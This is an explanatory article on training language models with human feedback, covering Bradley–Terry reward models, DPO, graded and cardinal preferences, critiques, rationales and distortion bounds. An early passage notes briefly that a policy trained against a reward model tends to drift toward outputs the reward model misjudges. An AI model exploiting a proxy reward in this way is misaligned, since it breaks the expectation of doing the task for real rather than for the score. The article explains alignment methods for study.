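# What Richer Feedback Adds to Binary Preference Comparisons in Training AI Models

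## What a preference comparison tells a model, and four ways to say more

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. For a language model, a person usually reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to write the kind of response that people pick. Each choice, called a preference comparison, records which response the person picked but not how much better it was or why.

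A person choosing between two answers nearly always knows more than the choice shows. The preferred answer may be far better or only slightly better, and the other may have a fault that the person could easily name. Researchers have collected this extra knowledge in several forms and trained models on it, hoping to learn more from each judgment. Plain comparisons already work fairly well. In 2022 OpenAI used them, together with some written examples, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

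### From choices to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. In the last step, the policy, which is the model that writes the answers, responded to further prompts. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its scores.

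No person judges anything in that last step. The policy learns what people like only through the reward model, which is why Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can be wrong, and training a policy to score well tends to steer it towards outputs that the reward model misjudges. OpenAI therefore also penalised the policy for moving far from its starting model.

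Training a reward model requires some rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Then

P(people prefer B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If B scores 1 point higher than A, the model predicts that people will prefer B 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 points gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

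The reward model starts out with poor scores and improves them by reducing a loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the choices people made. For one comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.05 if the reward model scored the winner 3 points above the loser, 0.69 if it scored them equally, and 3.05 if it scored the winner 3 points below. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap equals, in size, the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. A comparison therefore changes the model very little if it already scored the winner well ahead, and much more if it scored the loser well ahead.

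Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank four to nine responses at a time, which was quicker than showing them pairs. A ranking of four responses contains 6 comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, and the loss above applies to each comparison.

Only the gap between two scores enters the formula. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions the same, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. OpenAI set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. Annotators don't report the size of a gap either. It is estimated from how consistently people choose, on this pair and on others that the reward model treats as similar.

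Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on comparisons directly, a method generally known as DPO. It takes as the score of a response

β × log (probability under the policy / probability under the reference model),

where the reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this training and β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move from it. Put these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss, and training raises the probability of winning responses relative to losing ones. Strictly, the conversion from policy to score includes one more term, which is very expensive to compute. That term depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO saves a good deal of machinery, but it learns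 from exactly the same choices as a reward model does, and whatever a choice leaves out is missing for DPO too.

### At most one bit

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it contains at most one bit of information, as Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, a study of teaching robots. It supplies the full bit only when both outcomes are equally likely beforehand. If a reward model's probabilities are accurate and it gives B a 73% chance of winning, the annotator's choice supplies 0.84 bits on average. At 95%, it supplies 0.28.

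A six-step scale can convey up to about 2.6 bits, and a written sentence has no comparable limit. Yang and colleagues argue that a person's choice of what to comment on is also evidence, which a comparison doesn't provide. Suppose a person watching a robot arm tells it to move farther from the stove. This amounts to a comparison, since the person would prefer a movement farther from the stove to the one they saw. But they could have commented on anything, such as the arm's speed or height, so moving farther from the stove is probably the change that would help most.

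### One pair of answers, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a user takes tablets for high blood pressure and asks a language model whether ibuprofen is safe. Response A is long and friendly, with neat headings. It explains how much to take, suggests taking it with food, and reassures the user that ibuprofen suits most people, but it doesn't mention the interaction with the tablets. Response B says in two plain sentences that ibuprofen can interfere with treatment for high blood pressure and that the user should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking any.

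B gives the right advice. According to the NHS's *Cautions with other medicines* page, people on blood-pressure medicines should tell their doctor before they start taking ibuprofen. How much A's omission matters depends on the patient. *The Effects of Pain and Analgesic Medications on Blood Pressure*, a medical review, cites a pooled analysis in which painkillers of ibuprofen's class raised average blood pressure by 3.3 mmHg, mostly in people who already had high blood pressure, though ibuprofen's own effect was negligible. The danger is greater for people who take both a diuretic and a drug that acts on the renin–angiotensin system, a hormone system that regulates blood pressure. *Frequency and Profiles of Drug Combinations Constituting the Triple Whammy in Japan* cites a meta-analysis in which adding a painkiller of this class to those two drugs was associated with roughly twice the risk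 of acute kidney injury.

An annotator who knows about the interaction reads both responses. Here is the same opinion in four formats:

| Format | What the annotator gives |
| --- | --- |
| Preference comparison | B is better than A. |
| Graded preference | B is much better than A. |
| Critique of A | "This ignores the blood-pressure tablets. Ibuprofen can interfere with them, so tell the user to check with a doctor or pharmacist first." |
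| Rationale for choosing B | "B is better because it warns about the blood-pressure tablets. A is friendlier and easier to read, but it leaves out what the user most needed to know." |

A graded preference is a comparison plus a strength, on a scale such as "slightly", "clearly" or "much" better. It doesn't record the reason for the preference. An annotator who dislikes long answers could rate the shorter answer "much better", and the label would be identical to one from an annotator who chose it for a different reason. Grades also provide less information than cardinal feedback, which gives the size of an improvement as a number that can be added up and compared across prompts. Nobody has established that two steps of "slightly better" make one "clearly better", or that one annotator's "much" is the same size as another's.

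A critique is a written assessment of a single response. It describes faults or merits and often includes ways to fix the faults. The annotator could have written the critique above without seeing B, and it does not establish which response is better, because B might have been worse. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. If B had also missed the interaction, the annotator would still have picked a winner, and the comparison would not record the problem.

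A rationale is the stated reason for preferring one response to the other. It connects a difference between the responses to the verdict. According to the rationale in the table, A has the better tone and layout, but these did not decide the verdict. From the critique alone, a reader could only guess that the missing warning did.

Three other kinds of feedback are easy to confuse with these. An absolute rating is a score for one response by itself, such as 2 out of 5 for A. An edit is a change to the response, such as a warning the annotator inserts into A's text. A demonstration is an answer the annotator writes for the AI model to imitate, like the ones OpenAI's contractors wrote at the start.

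Real datasets often mix the formats. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 response pairs from the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five people judged each pair. Each chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid, and then justified the choice in one or two sentences. To get a single label per pair, the team recorded the grades as numbers from −3 to 3, averaged the three that agreed most and rounded the result. Averaging treats the steps of the scale as equal in size, so in practice the grades were used as cardinal feedback. A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), contains critiques and edits. One group of annotators wrote free-text feedback on a response, and a separate group revised the response to follow it.

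These data allow a rough check on the argument from bits. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field, estimated how much each part of an annotator's feedback helps to predict which response the majority preferred. The bare choice supplied most of the information, and the grade and the written reason added only a little. This test favours comparisons, because the thing to predict was itself a comparison. When the target was instead the strength of the annotator's own preference, the written reasons added about 0.9 bits beyond the choice, out of at most 1.6 for three levels of strength. Some of that gain may be trivial, since an annotator can write "slightly better" in the reason itself. How informative a format is seems to depend on what the model is supposed to learn from it.

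Written feedback also suits generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, whereas the reward models described so far output only a score. In the form that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model receives instructions, the user's prompt and both responses, then writes an explanation and names A or B. The reward comes from the model's confidence in its verdict, measured as the log-probability of the word that names the winner. Shown the ibuprofen pair, a good generative reward model would write something close to the annotator's rationale and then choose B. *Think Twice* (2025) also distinguishes reasoning reward models, which explicitly work through the problem before choosing, though the boundary between these and other generative models is not sharp. Because all these models output text, developers can train them on human critiques and rationales,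 or check their explanations against the human ones.

### Why comparisons became the standard

The modern form of the method dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues used it to train simulated robots and Atari players, before it was applied to language models. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the learner close to the performance of one that had access to the true reward. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but people could recognise one, so the researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons of their own, made in under an hour.

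"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores mainly because people gave them more consistently. The paper also tested both with a program in place of the human, so that every answer was correct. On the robotics tasks, comparisons still worked much better than scores, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in scale that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better. So part of the early advantage of comparisons came from the mathematics of fitting a reward model, not from human inconsistency.

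With text, the case for comparisons rested more on the annotators. Ratings require annotators to share a scale, while choosing the better of two responses does not. The usual problems with ratings, listed in the 2026 survey, are that people use scales differently from one another, crowd towards the middle, and are swayed by the order in which they see things. Recognising a good answer is also much easier than writing one, which Lambert gives as a core reason why preference data works so well. Developers can now train on automatic checks where an answer is verifiably right or wrong, as in mathematics or code. But Wang and colleagues point out that no such check exists for the pace or plot of a story, so human preferences are still needed there.

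Comparisons became so standard that developers who collected richer judgments still trained only on the comparisons. OpenAI's contractors rated answers from 1 to 7 and flagged specific faults such as invented facts, but OpenAI used these for evaluation, and the reward model learned only from the rankings. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, but Lambert reports that the company reduced these to a simple choice before training. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert says that almost everyone still trains on pairs with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The lecture describes written critiques as a richer signal that is harder to collect and not often used extensively.

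### What richer feedback has to improve on

Writing a critique takes longer than choosing the better answer, so ideally training would need fewer critiques than comparisons. To learn from comparisons alone that a missed drug interaction outweighs a friendly tone, a reward model probably needs many pairs in which the friendlier response is less safe. If an annotator names the missed interaction in a critique or rationale, the model might need far fewer examples, provided training can use that text.

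Annotators also make mistakes. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other on the better response only about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts disagreement on close pairs but almost none when one response is far better, and people make mistakes on those pairs too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random. An annotator who had never heard of the interaction would pick A, adding one reversed label to the set of comparisons. A grade of "much better" could give that label extra weight, and a rationale would add a fluent but wrong explanation. But a reason such as "A is more thorough" at least lets a reviewer see what the annotator overlooked.

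The last difficulty is that too many explanations fit the same choice. "B is better" fits a rule that rewards warnings about drug interactions as well as it fits one that rewards short answers without headings. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which includes the choice but not the qualities that decided it, so the reward model has to rely on patterns across similar pairs. If most winning answers elsewhere in the data are long and neatly laid out, those patterns favour A. Length and layout are surface features here, properties that often accompany the better answer without being the reason people prefer it. A rationale names the reason, but a reward model could learn to repeat "it warns about the tablets" and still score by length.

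## Why the strength of a preference matters

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models, each better than the other on some prompts. Comparisons show which model's response was preferred on each prompt, but the choice may depend on how strongly it was preferred. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that comparisons are therefore the wrong kind of data for making this choice, however many the developer collects.

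Their example has three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, which is worth 100. On each of the other two prompts, B's answer has slightly better style, which is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is ahead by 99.6 in total value. The comparison data contain only the wins, not these values.

### The argument and its proof

The argument has three premises:

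- Training trades prompts off against each other. A change that improves the answer to one prompt can make the answer to another worse.
- The right trade depends on how much each improvement matters.
- A comparison records every improvement as one win, whatever its size.

If all three hold, no training method that uses only comparisons can be sure of finding the best model.

Whitfill and Slocum checked whether training makes such trades by following 100 held-out examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples finished with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those examples may have been mislabelled, in which case a model that learned the correct preference would do worse on them. So 27% could overstate the amount of trading, though it would be surprising if there were none.

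The claim about the right trade comes from economic theory. Suppose the developer's preferences between whole models are consistent in the standard ways (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, for instance). Then there is a set of scores r(x, y), one for each response y to each prompt x, such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher total

Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y),

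where the sum runs over all prompts and responses and π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes nothing, as with Bradley–Terry scores. Doubling every score for one prompt does change something, because that prompt then counts for twice as much against the others. But it doesn't change which response wins on that prompt, so comparisons can't detect it.

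A binary comparison records which answer a person prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it. Two models might differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem, with one model giving the better medical answer and the other writing the better poem. Two people, Ana and Ben, agree on which answer is better in both cases, so they produce identical comparisons. But Ana cares more about the medical question and wants the first model, while Ben cares more about the poem and wants the second. A training method that receives the same data from both will make the same choice for both, so at least one of them will get the wrong model. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because Ana and Ben would agree on those too.

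The theorem concerns what a method can *always* do, not how often comparisons lead to the wrong model or how much worse that model is. If one available model is best on every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it. The theorem also covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. If Ana and Ben were asked whether they would rather have the better medical answer or the better poem, they would disagree, and they could show this with a simple choice, without giving a number. Same-prompt comparisons lack this information about trades between prompts, and cardinal feedback is one way to supply it.

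### Do choices reveal strength anyway?

Ana and Ben choose the same way every time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people choose more consistently when they prefer one response more strongly. If Ana and Ben chose this way, Ana would pick the better medical answer more reliably than the better poem, Ben would do the reverse, and their data would differ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that with enough repeated choices from one such person, a Bradley–Terry model would recover how much each response is worth to that person (their utilities).

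Whitfill and Slocum reply that how often a response wins is a poor guide to how much the win matters. A response that corrects an obvious typo and one that corrects a dangerous dose will both win nearly every time, so Bradley–Terry treats the two improvements as equally large. An important improvement can also look like a weak preference. If most annotators don't know about an interaction between two drugs, the response that mentions it may win only slightly more than half the time. This seems to me their best objection.

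They raise two other objections. The first is that real datasets usually contain one comparison per pair, so nobody observes how often a response would win, though a reward model partly makes up for this by learning from similar pairs. The second is that their annotators' stated values don't follow the logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley–Terry. This objection fails because Bradley–Terry uses the logistic function for the randomness in a single choice and doesn't predict how improvements of different sizes are spread across a dataset.

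Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that a developer would need to know in advance how inconsistency in people's choices relates to the strength of their preferences. Suppose people choose each response with probability proportional to its utility, so that a response worth 2 beats a response worth 1 two times in three. Under this rule, which is also a form of Bradley–Terry, a response worth 200 beats one worth 100 just as often, although the improvement is a hundred times larger. Zhao and colleagues prove that comparisons of this kind can still lead to a very poor model.

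### How much a comparison-trained model can lose

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Whitfill and Slocum, but several groups have studied the related problem of how far a model trained on comparisons can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They measure the shortfall by distortion, which is the best achievable average divided by the trained model's average. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had.

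The closest result to the medical example is from Zhao and colleagues. They describe a language model as a collection of strategies from pretraining and a rule that assigns prompts to strategies. The rule can't distinguish every prompt, so it assigns some very different prompts to the same strategy. Suppose a quick, direct strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0 on three prompts the rule can't distinguish, and a careful strategy is worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but its total value is 2, while the careful strategy's is 2.6. Zhao and colleagues prove that even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the worst-case distortion grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

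They think this is why comparisons are bad at teaching models to check their own reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It usually preferred the answer without backtracking. That preference is reasonable on any one question, since both answers were right and the one without backtracking was shorter. Backtracking helps on other questions, where the direct approach fails.

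Gölz and colleagues study a different case, with one prompt and many users who want different things. They let utilities run from 0 to 1 and assume that each user prefers A to B with probability σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B)), where a larger k means more reliable choices. With k = 5, a user who gets a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B picks A 99% of the time, while a user who gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B picks B 62% of the time. If one user in five is of the first kind and the rest are of the second, A and B each win half the comparisons, although A's average utility is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. If there are many answers like B, and each user supplies only one comparison, no method can pick out A.

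From cases like this they derive a minimum for the worst-case distortion of any method that gets one comparison per user:

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This is 1.08 at k = 1 and about 2.5 at k = 5. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that it rises with k because choices that follow utility more reliably reveal less about the size of the difference in utility. A user who always picks the better answer gives no sign of whether it was slightly or far better.

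Standard RLHF has somewhat higher distortion than this minimum. Given unlimited data and complete freedom in setting scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks each response by how often it would beat a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this is the Borda count, a voting rule that favours answers many people find acceptable over answers a few people need badly. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice the minimum, or at most about 5 when k = 5.

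Gölz and colleagues also found cases where RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with k when the policy must stay close to its starting model. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to write. Without the mismatch, the distortion grows only in proportion to k, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

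These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person. A method that gave everyone the same mix of coffees had an average distortion of 1.28 for its worst-served group. Letting the choice depend on each person's groups cut this to 1.08, still using only comparisons. Knowing a person's groups can therefore make up for some of the missing information about preference strength, at least when members of a group want similar things.

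A small amount of cardinal feedback may also help a lot. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that keeps distortion below a constant using a number of numerical questions that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of options. In practice, this might mean asking annotators to flag especially bad answers or to rate the strength of a few of their preferences.

### From grades to money

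Whitfill and Slocum reject five-point scales as a way to measure the strength of a preference because 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5. I think they are right, but grades still solve part of the problem. If Ana marks the medical answer "much better" and the poem "slightly better", and Ben does the reverse, their data differ and the simple version of the proof no longer works.

Grades alone still don't show whether several small improvements outweigh a large one. In the original example, an annotator would grade the medical fix "much better" and each stylistic gain "slightly better". An annotator who values the medical fix at 100 and each stylistic gain at 0.2 wants model A, while one who values them at 1.5 and 1 wants model B, yet both could give the same grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) estimates the spacing between grades from data, but this relies on an assumption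 about how people produce grades, much as Bradley–Terry relies on one about how they make choices.

People could also rank improvements between answers by size. If going from answer A to answer B is as big an improvement as going from B to C, then going from A to C is twice as big, and no one has to give a numerical rating. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, enough of these rankings determine utilities up to a linear transformation. Their method infers the rankings from signals such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. Fast choices may have the same weakness as frequent wins, though, because an obvious typo is also quick to spot.

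Whitfill and Slocum use money. They ask for an annotator's willingness to pay, meaning the largest sum the annotator would happily spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. If w is that sum, the reward model learns by reducing

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)².

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a wider reward gap in favour of the winner always lowers the loss. Here the loss is lowest when the gap equals w, the improvement's dollar value, so an improvement worth $5 should get five times the gap of one worth $1. The same change to DPO gives a method called cardinal DPO, or CDPO. With enough data, a reward model trained this way provably always leads to the best available model.

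That proof assumes that money has linear value, so that the hundredth dollar matters as much as the first. This is plausible for small sums, but less so when an error could put someone in hospital. A rich annotator may also offer more than a poor one for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum deal with this by dividing each annotator's sums by their standard deviation. But annotators in their study judged different items, so this would scale down the sums of anyone who happened to get more serious cases.

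The annotators also stated sums without paying them. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to support the claim that stated and paid sums don't differ greatly. The rescaling would remove the exaggeration if everyone exaggerated by the same factor, but not if people exaggerated more for dramatic errors than for dull ones.

### Testing willingness to pay

Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, gave more than 25,000 such judgments. The response pairs came from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum released the judgments as CardinalPrefs. Some of the values are not in money, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting one reference improvement to 1 and having annotators value the rest against it. The annotators reported that giving a number made each item take roughly 6–10% longer.

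The values look sensible in the paper's two printed examples. For a question about common data structures, where the worse response was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", the improvement scored 6.34, while a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family" scored 0.13. However, the annotators agreed with each other only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared items.

To check whether the numbers contained more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model with CDPO and one with DPO, then used both to predict the values of held-out pairs. The CDPO model's squared error was 55.92% lower. But it had been trained on numbers of this kind and the DPO model only on winners, so some of the gain could come from learning the typical size of the values rather than which improvements matter more.

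They then ran three experiments on whether the numbers lead to better models. One compared two models that differed on just three prompts, few enough for an annotator to judge which model was better overall. Training adjusted only the share of each model in a blend. In this setup, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while CDPO favours the model whose improvements add up to more. Over 401 trials, CDPO favoured the model that the annotator preferred 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for DPO.

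Counting wins was usually good enough. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16 (both counted as right when the annotator had no preference). This is the most direct test of the argument, and the result supports it. But Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after seeing promising results, which probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

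The next experiment replaced people with a reward model, whose scores were treated as correct. CDPO trained on the difference between two responses' scores, and DPO only on which score was higher. Both started from the same version of Mistral-7B, a small open model. CDPO ended with an average score 50% higher than DPO's, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with a big difference in score, which is consistent with the argument. However, the labels had no errors, and the reward model that supplied them also scored the results. Labels from human annotators who agree 67% of the time are unlikely to speed up training nearly as much.

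The last experiment repeated this training with the human values from CardinalPrefs. Except in the last row, the table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model favoured the response the annotator preferred.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
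| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. But neither model predicted the annotators' choices much better than chance, which is 50%. The results also depended heavily on DPO's constant β. At β = 0.01, CDPO's unweighted accuracy was 65.0% against 50.0% for DPO, and at β = 0.25 both got 34.0%. CDPO was ahead on both weighted measures at all three values of β they tried, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

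On Arena-Hard, CDPO beat GPT-4 about 55% more often than DPO did, but this was an increase of only 2.1 percentage points, and both models still lost in the great majority of cases. On three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, including MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

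## How graded labels enter the training loss, and what they gain

Many developers ask annotators to grade how much better the preferred response is, with labels such as "slightly better" or "much better". The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(s), where s is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score, so it ignores the grade. Researchers have changed this loss in several ways to use the grades, but the gains on human data have mostly been small. Meta used one of these changes for Llama 2 and dropped it for Llama 3.

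### Four ways to change the loss

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons, each with one of four grades: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", and "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with a larger margin for a higher grade:

−log σ(s − m).

One set of margins was 3, 2, 1 and 0. With a margin of 3, the loss when the preferred response scores 3 points higher than the other is the same as the loss without a margin if the two scores were equal.

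At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the number outside the logarithm. They multiplied the loss by a weight w, which was 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better":

−w × log σ(s).

This has the same effect as putting each "much better" pair into the data three times.

According to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Apple took a different approach in 2024 and treated grades as soft labels. A soft label p is the probability that the preferred response really is the better one, and the loss becomes

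−p × log σ(s) − (1 − p) × log σ(−s).

The top grade might get a p of 0.95, and the lower ones 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

In all three methods somebody has to choose the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues, who make this objection in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let training find them through ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for data such as star ratings. They divide the range of possible score gaps into bands, one for each grade. Gaps near zero fall in the band for ties, somewhat larger ones in "slightly better", and so on. The model learns the thresholds between bands along with the scores. The method assumes that an annotator perceives the gap with some random error and reports the band where it lands. If that error follows a logistic distribution, the probability of a grade whose band runs from a to b is

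σ(b − s) − σ(a − s),

and the likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. The top band has no upper end, so for "much better" the loss simplifies to −log σ(s − a). That is Meta's margin loss with a learned margin. For the lower grades, however, the likelihood loss also penalises a gap that is too wide.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an all-threshold loss, which applies a logistic loss at every threshold, based on whether the gap is on the correct side, and adds up the results. A prediction that is three grades off is on the wrong side of three thresholds, so it has a larger loss than a prediction that is one grade off.

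Both ordinal losses need a penalty on large thresholds. Once every training pair is in its correct band, doubling all the scores and thresholds still lowers the loss, so without the penalty, training would keep increasing them.

Suppose a reward model currently scores the winner 1 point above the loser. The table shows how each loss treats the pair if the annotator graded the winner "much better" or only "slightly better". The gradient measures how strongly training on the pair pushes the two scores apart. For the ordinal losses, the example assumes thresholds at ±1, ±2 and ±3.

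| Loss | "Much better": loss | Gradient | Stops pushing at a gap of | "Slightly better": gradient | Stops pushing at a gap of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0.313 | 0.27 | never | 0.27 | never |
| Margin of 3 or 1 | 2.127 | 0.88 | never | 0.50 | never |
| Weight of 3 or 1 | 0.940 | 0.81 | never | 0.27 | never |
| Soft label of 0.95 or 0.75 | 0.363 | 0.22 | 2.94 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Ordinal, likelihood | 2.127 | 0.88 | never | 0.23 | 1.5 |
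| Ordinal, all-threshold | 4.327 | 2.30 | never | 0.30 | 1.4 |

For the "much better" pair, only the soft label pushes the scores apart less strongly than the plain loss. Its push stops at a gap of 2.94, because σ(2.94) equals the label's value of 0.95, and beyond that gap it pulls the scores back together. The margin and the weight have similar gradients at a gap of 1, but at a gap of 5 the gradient is still 0.12 with the margin and only 0.02 with the weight. Margins therefore tend to spread the scores out.

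### What each loss assumes about the scale

A margin treats the grade as a gap between the two responses' scores. Whoever sets the margins at 3, 2, 1 and 0 is deciding that a "significantly better" response should score about three points higher than the other, and a "slightly better" one about one point higher.

Weighting the loss by grade makes pairs with higher grades count more, but it doesn't specify how far apart the two responses' rewards should be. If everyone prefers the same response, the plain and weighted losses both push the rewards apart without limit. The weight matters when labels conflict or when the model can't fit every pair. Suppose one annotator finds A much better, with a weight of 3, and two find B slightly better, with a weight of 1 each. Under the plain loss, the best prediction is that A wins a third of the time. Under the weighted loss, it is that A wins 60% of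 the time, because A has 3 of the 5 points of weight. This comes close to adding up the value of improvements, as Whitfill and Slocum wanted, provided that "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better".

Soft labels treat the strength of a preference as the share of people who hold it, but a widely shared preference can be weak. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer with an obvious typo corrected, but most would call it only slightly better. Labeling that comparison 0.75 would train the model as if a quarter of people preferred the typo.

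Ordinal regression assumes the least about spacing, but it assumes all annotators share the same thresholds. In its symmetric form, it also assumes that "A is much better" begins at the same distance from zero as "B is much better".

### Why graded labels can be less noisy

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) work out that graded labels should help if they are right on average. Each label is a number Z: 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better, 0.5 if the two are the same, and perhaps 0.75 if A is slightly better. Training uses Z in place of p in the soft-label loss. The labels are right on average if the mean of Z across annotators equals the share of people who prefer A.

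Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If annotators must choose a side, 80% of the labels will be 1 and 20% will be 0, so the average is 0.8. If annotators may also answer "the same", 60% of the labels could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5, which also averages 0.8. The soft-label loss is linear in the label Z, so both sets of labels give any reward model the same expected loss. With unlimited data, it wouldn't matter which set a developer used.

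With limited data, the choice of label does matter because the labels have different variances, 0.16 for the forced choices and 0.06 when "the same" is allowed. Liu and colleagues generalize this by randomly converting graded labels into binary ones, so that a label of 0.75 becomes 1 with probability 75% and 0 otherwise. The converted labels have the same distribution as ordinary binary labels, so a binary label is equivalent to a graded label with added random noise.

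A flexible reward model can fit some of that noise. Rademacher complexity measures this danger by asking how well the losses of some model in a family can be made to match random plus and minus signs. It appears in a standard bound, which holds with high probability:

expected loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2 × complexity + a term that shrinks as data grow.

For any fixed set of signs, the best match is the maximum of functions that are linear in the labels, so it is convex in the labels. By Jensen's inequality, adding noise that averages zero can raise the complexity but never lower it. The complexity is therefore no higher with graded labels than with binary labels, and it is lowest when each label is the exact share of people who prefer A.

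The theorem does not quantify the improvement, and a lower bound on the possible error does not guarantee a lower error. The theorem also depends heavily on the labels being right on average. If 95% of people prefer the version with the typo corrected but annotators call it "slightly better", the label of 0.75 is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. This would make the condition more plausible, but annotators would be estimating how many people prefer a response instead of how much better it is.

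### Why ties are worth keeping

Developers often discard ties because the plain loss requires a winner, but ties are evidence that the two responses are close. In the example where 60% of annotators choose A and 40% answer "the same", discarding the ties leaves only labels that favour A, so the model learns that A always wins. The soft-label loss gives each tie a p of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together, and the model learns that A wins 80% of the time.

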